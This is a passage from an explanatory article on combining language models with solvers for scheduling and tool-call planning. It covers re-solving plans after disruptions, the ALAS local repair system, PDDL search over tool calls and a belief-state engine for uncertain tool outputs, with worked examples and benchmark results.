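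Solving again is also useful when the old plan passes the check. Suppose the tool had reported a fourth worker from hour 3. The old 12-hour plan would still be feasible, but C and D could now run side by side, and the project could end at hour 10. A system that solves again only after a failed check would miss this improvement. Solving after every message would find it, but may keep changing people's plans for little benefit, so the objective can include a penalty for each task that moves.

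The language model becomes useful again if the solver proves that no schedule meets a deadline. Somebody then has to decide whether to relax the deadline, the crew size, or another constraint. The model can suggest a change, such as borrowing a worker for two hours, and the solver can check whether the project then meets the deadline.

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a similar loop that includes a person. Its planner uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold. When a user reports a failure during operation, or the planner finds no solution, language-model agents propose a change to the formal model. The system updates the model and plans again once the user has approved the change, so the user can catch a misreading that would otherwise go unnoticed.

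### Repairing only part of the schedule

Chang and Gerng argue against computing a whole new schedule after every disruption because they assume this moves too much unfinished work around the factory. In their system, ALAS, each machine has an agent that tracks the machine's queue and repairs it locally.

The worked example has five jobs and three machines. A classical method produced a starting schedule 19 time units long. One machine then breaks down from time 5 to time 8. That machine's agent delays the next task and notifies the agents of the machines that depend on it, which delay their own tasks in turn. These delays lengthen the schedule to 26 units.

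The agents then reorder the queues. They move two tasks, each the last step of its job, to the end of the broken machine's queue, so that two other tasks can start 7 units earlier. Starting one of these two earlier requires moving half-finished goods early, which the agents accept because the penalty is only one unit. The final schedule is 22 units long. The two phases correspond to shifting and then reordering the tasks in the disturbed five-task project.

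Chang and Gerng give no lower bound for the disrupted example, so a schedule shorter than 22 may be possible. They also tested ALAS with 20 random machine failures on standard job shops with up to 50 jobs and 20 machines. Its schedules were on average 19.8 per cent longer than the reference values. The gap was larger for the learned schedulers and for the methods in which a program or a language model evolves dispatching rules. Part of ALAS's gap may be unavoidable, since a machine that breaks down loses working time however well the schedule is repaired.

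The experiment doesn't test the main argument for local repair because it doesn't compare ALAS with a solver that reschedules the remaining tasks. Such a solver could include the same penalty for moving half-finished goods and would evaluate all the possible moves together. ALAS also depends on a language model to write its agents' code, and Chang and Gerng note that complex or high-risk uses may need human oversight of that code. They haven't yet tried ALAS in a real factory.

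*CASCADE* combines the two approaches. It starts with the agents nearest to the disruption and involves more agents only when the local repair fails its checks.

### Searching for the order of tool calls

The same division of labour can organise an agent's own tool calls. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), a program converts the list of available tools into a PDDL model. Each tool's required inputs become preconditions, and its outputs become effects. The language model only specifies which results the user wants, and a classical search then finds the shortest sequence of calls that provides them.

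Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The coordinates and dates aren't available until the tools return them, so the planner tracks only whether it will have some latitude or some date. Its plan has five calls: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. After the Paris forecast, the language model proposes another city lookup because it has no coordinates for Nice. It later proposes a date lookup for Tuesday, which brings the total to seven calls. A program accepts each addition only if the rest of the plan still works. To prevent invented inputs, the language model must also point to the place in the conversation or in an earlier tool output that each value comes from.

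The search runs again if a call fails, doesn't return an expected output or leaves the remaining plan invalid. If the search tries every reachable state without finding a plan, the request is impossible with the tools as the PDDL model describes them. The tests with impossible tasks showed that agents that plan in text seldom reach this conclusion.

With three models on four benchmarks of tool use, the system beat a standard tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons, by up to 28.9 percentage points. When Shrestha and colleagues replaced the search with plans written by a language model and left the rest of the system unchanged, performance fell by up to 16.8 points. The drop was smaller with GPT-5 mini, so the benefit of search may shrink as models get better at planning. A simpler program that followed the dependencies between tools kept most of the gain. Search helped further where one call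 can undo another's result, for instance by switching off a phone setting that a later call needs.

The language model still has to judge whether the goals match the request, whether an extra lookup is needed and whether a forecast is for the right city. It can correct a mistake about a forecast by making another call, but if a tool sends a message or books a ticket, checking the result afterwards can't undo the call.

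This system puts calls in order but doesn't handle durations or capacity. Its plans could still give a scheduler the precedence constraints, which even GPT-5 sometimes got wrong in PeakBench.

### Tool outputs that may be wrong

The loop above treats each tool output as a fact, but an outdated roster can look just like a current one. The Belief-State Engine, from Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, replaces the single recorded state with a probability for each possible state. A program outside the language model updates these probabilities after every action and output:

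predicted(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over all states s

new b(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · predicted(s′) / N

Here b(s) is the current probability of state s, and T is the chance that action a turns s into s′. Z is the chance of seeing output o if the true state is s′, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose an agent at hour 3 of the five-task project thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that two workers will leave at hour 5. If they are leaving, there is a 40 per cent chance that the roster is out of date and still shows three workers. If they are staying, it always shows three. If the agent checks the roster and it shows three, the probability that the workers are leaving falls to 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1), or about 15 per cent.

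If C goes first, the project takes 12 hours if the workers stay and 17 if they leave. If D goes first, it takes 12 or 15 hours, so starting with D is better whenever there is any chance of a shortage. A solver given three workers as a fixed number would rate the two orders equally, because both take 12 hours when nobody leaves.

The language model receives only the probabilities, not the raw record of past actions and outputs. Two histories that amount to the same evidence therefore give it the same input, even if their text differs. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the model's choices then depend only on the probabilities, which are enough information for an optimal decision-maker. The choices may still not be optimal, because the language model picks the action.

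The engine improved the agent's rewards, the accuracy of its probabilities and the consistency of its decisions on both a simulated cyberattack and the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. One baseline was an agent that tracked its uncertainty in words.

Chattopadhayay and Halder assume that the probabilities T and Z are known. For a staffing tool, somebody would have to measure how often the roster is out of date and how often workers leave at short notice. With many tasks, machines and workers, there are too many possible states to list, so a realistic system would have to track only the few facts that could change its next action.
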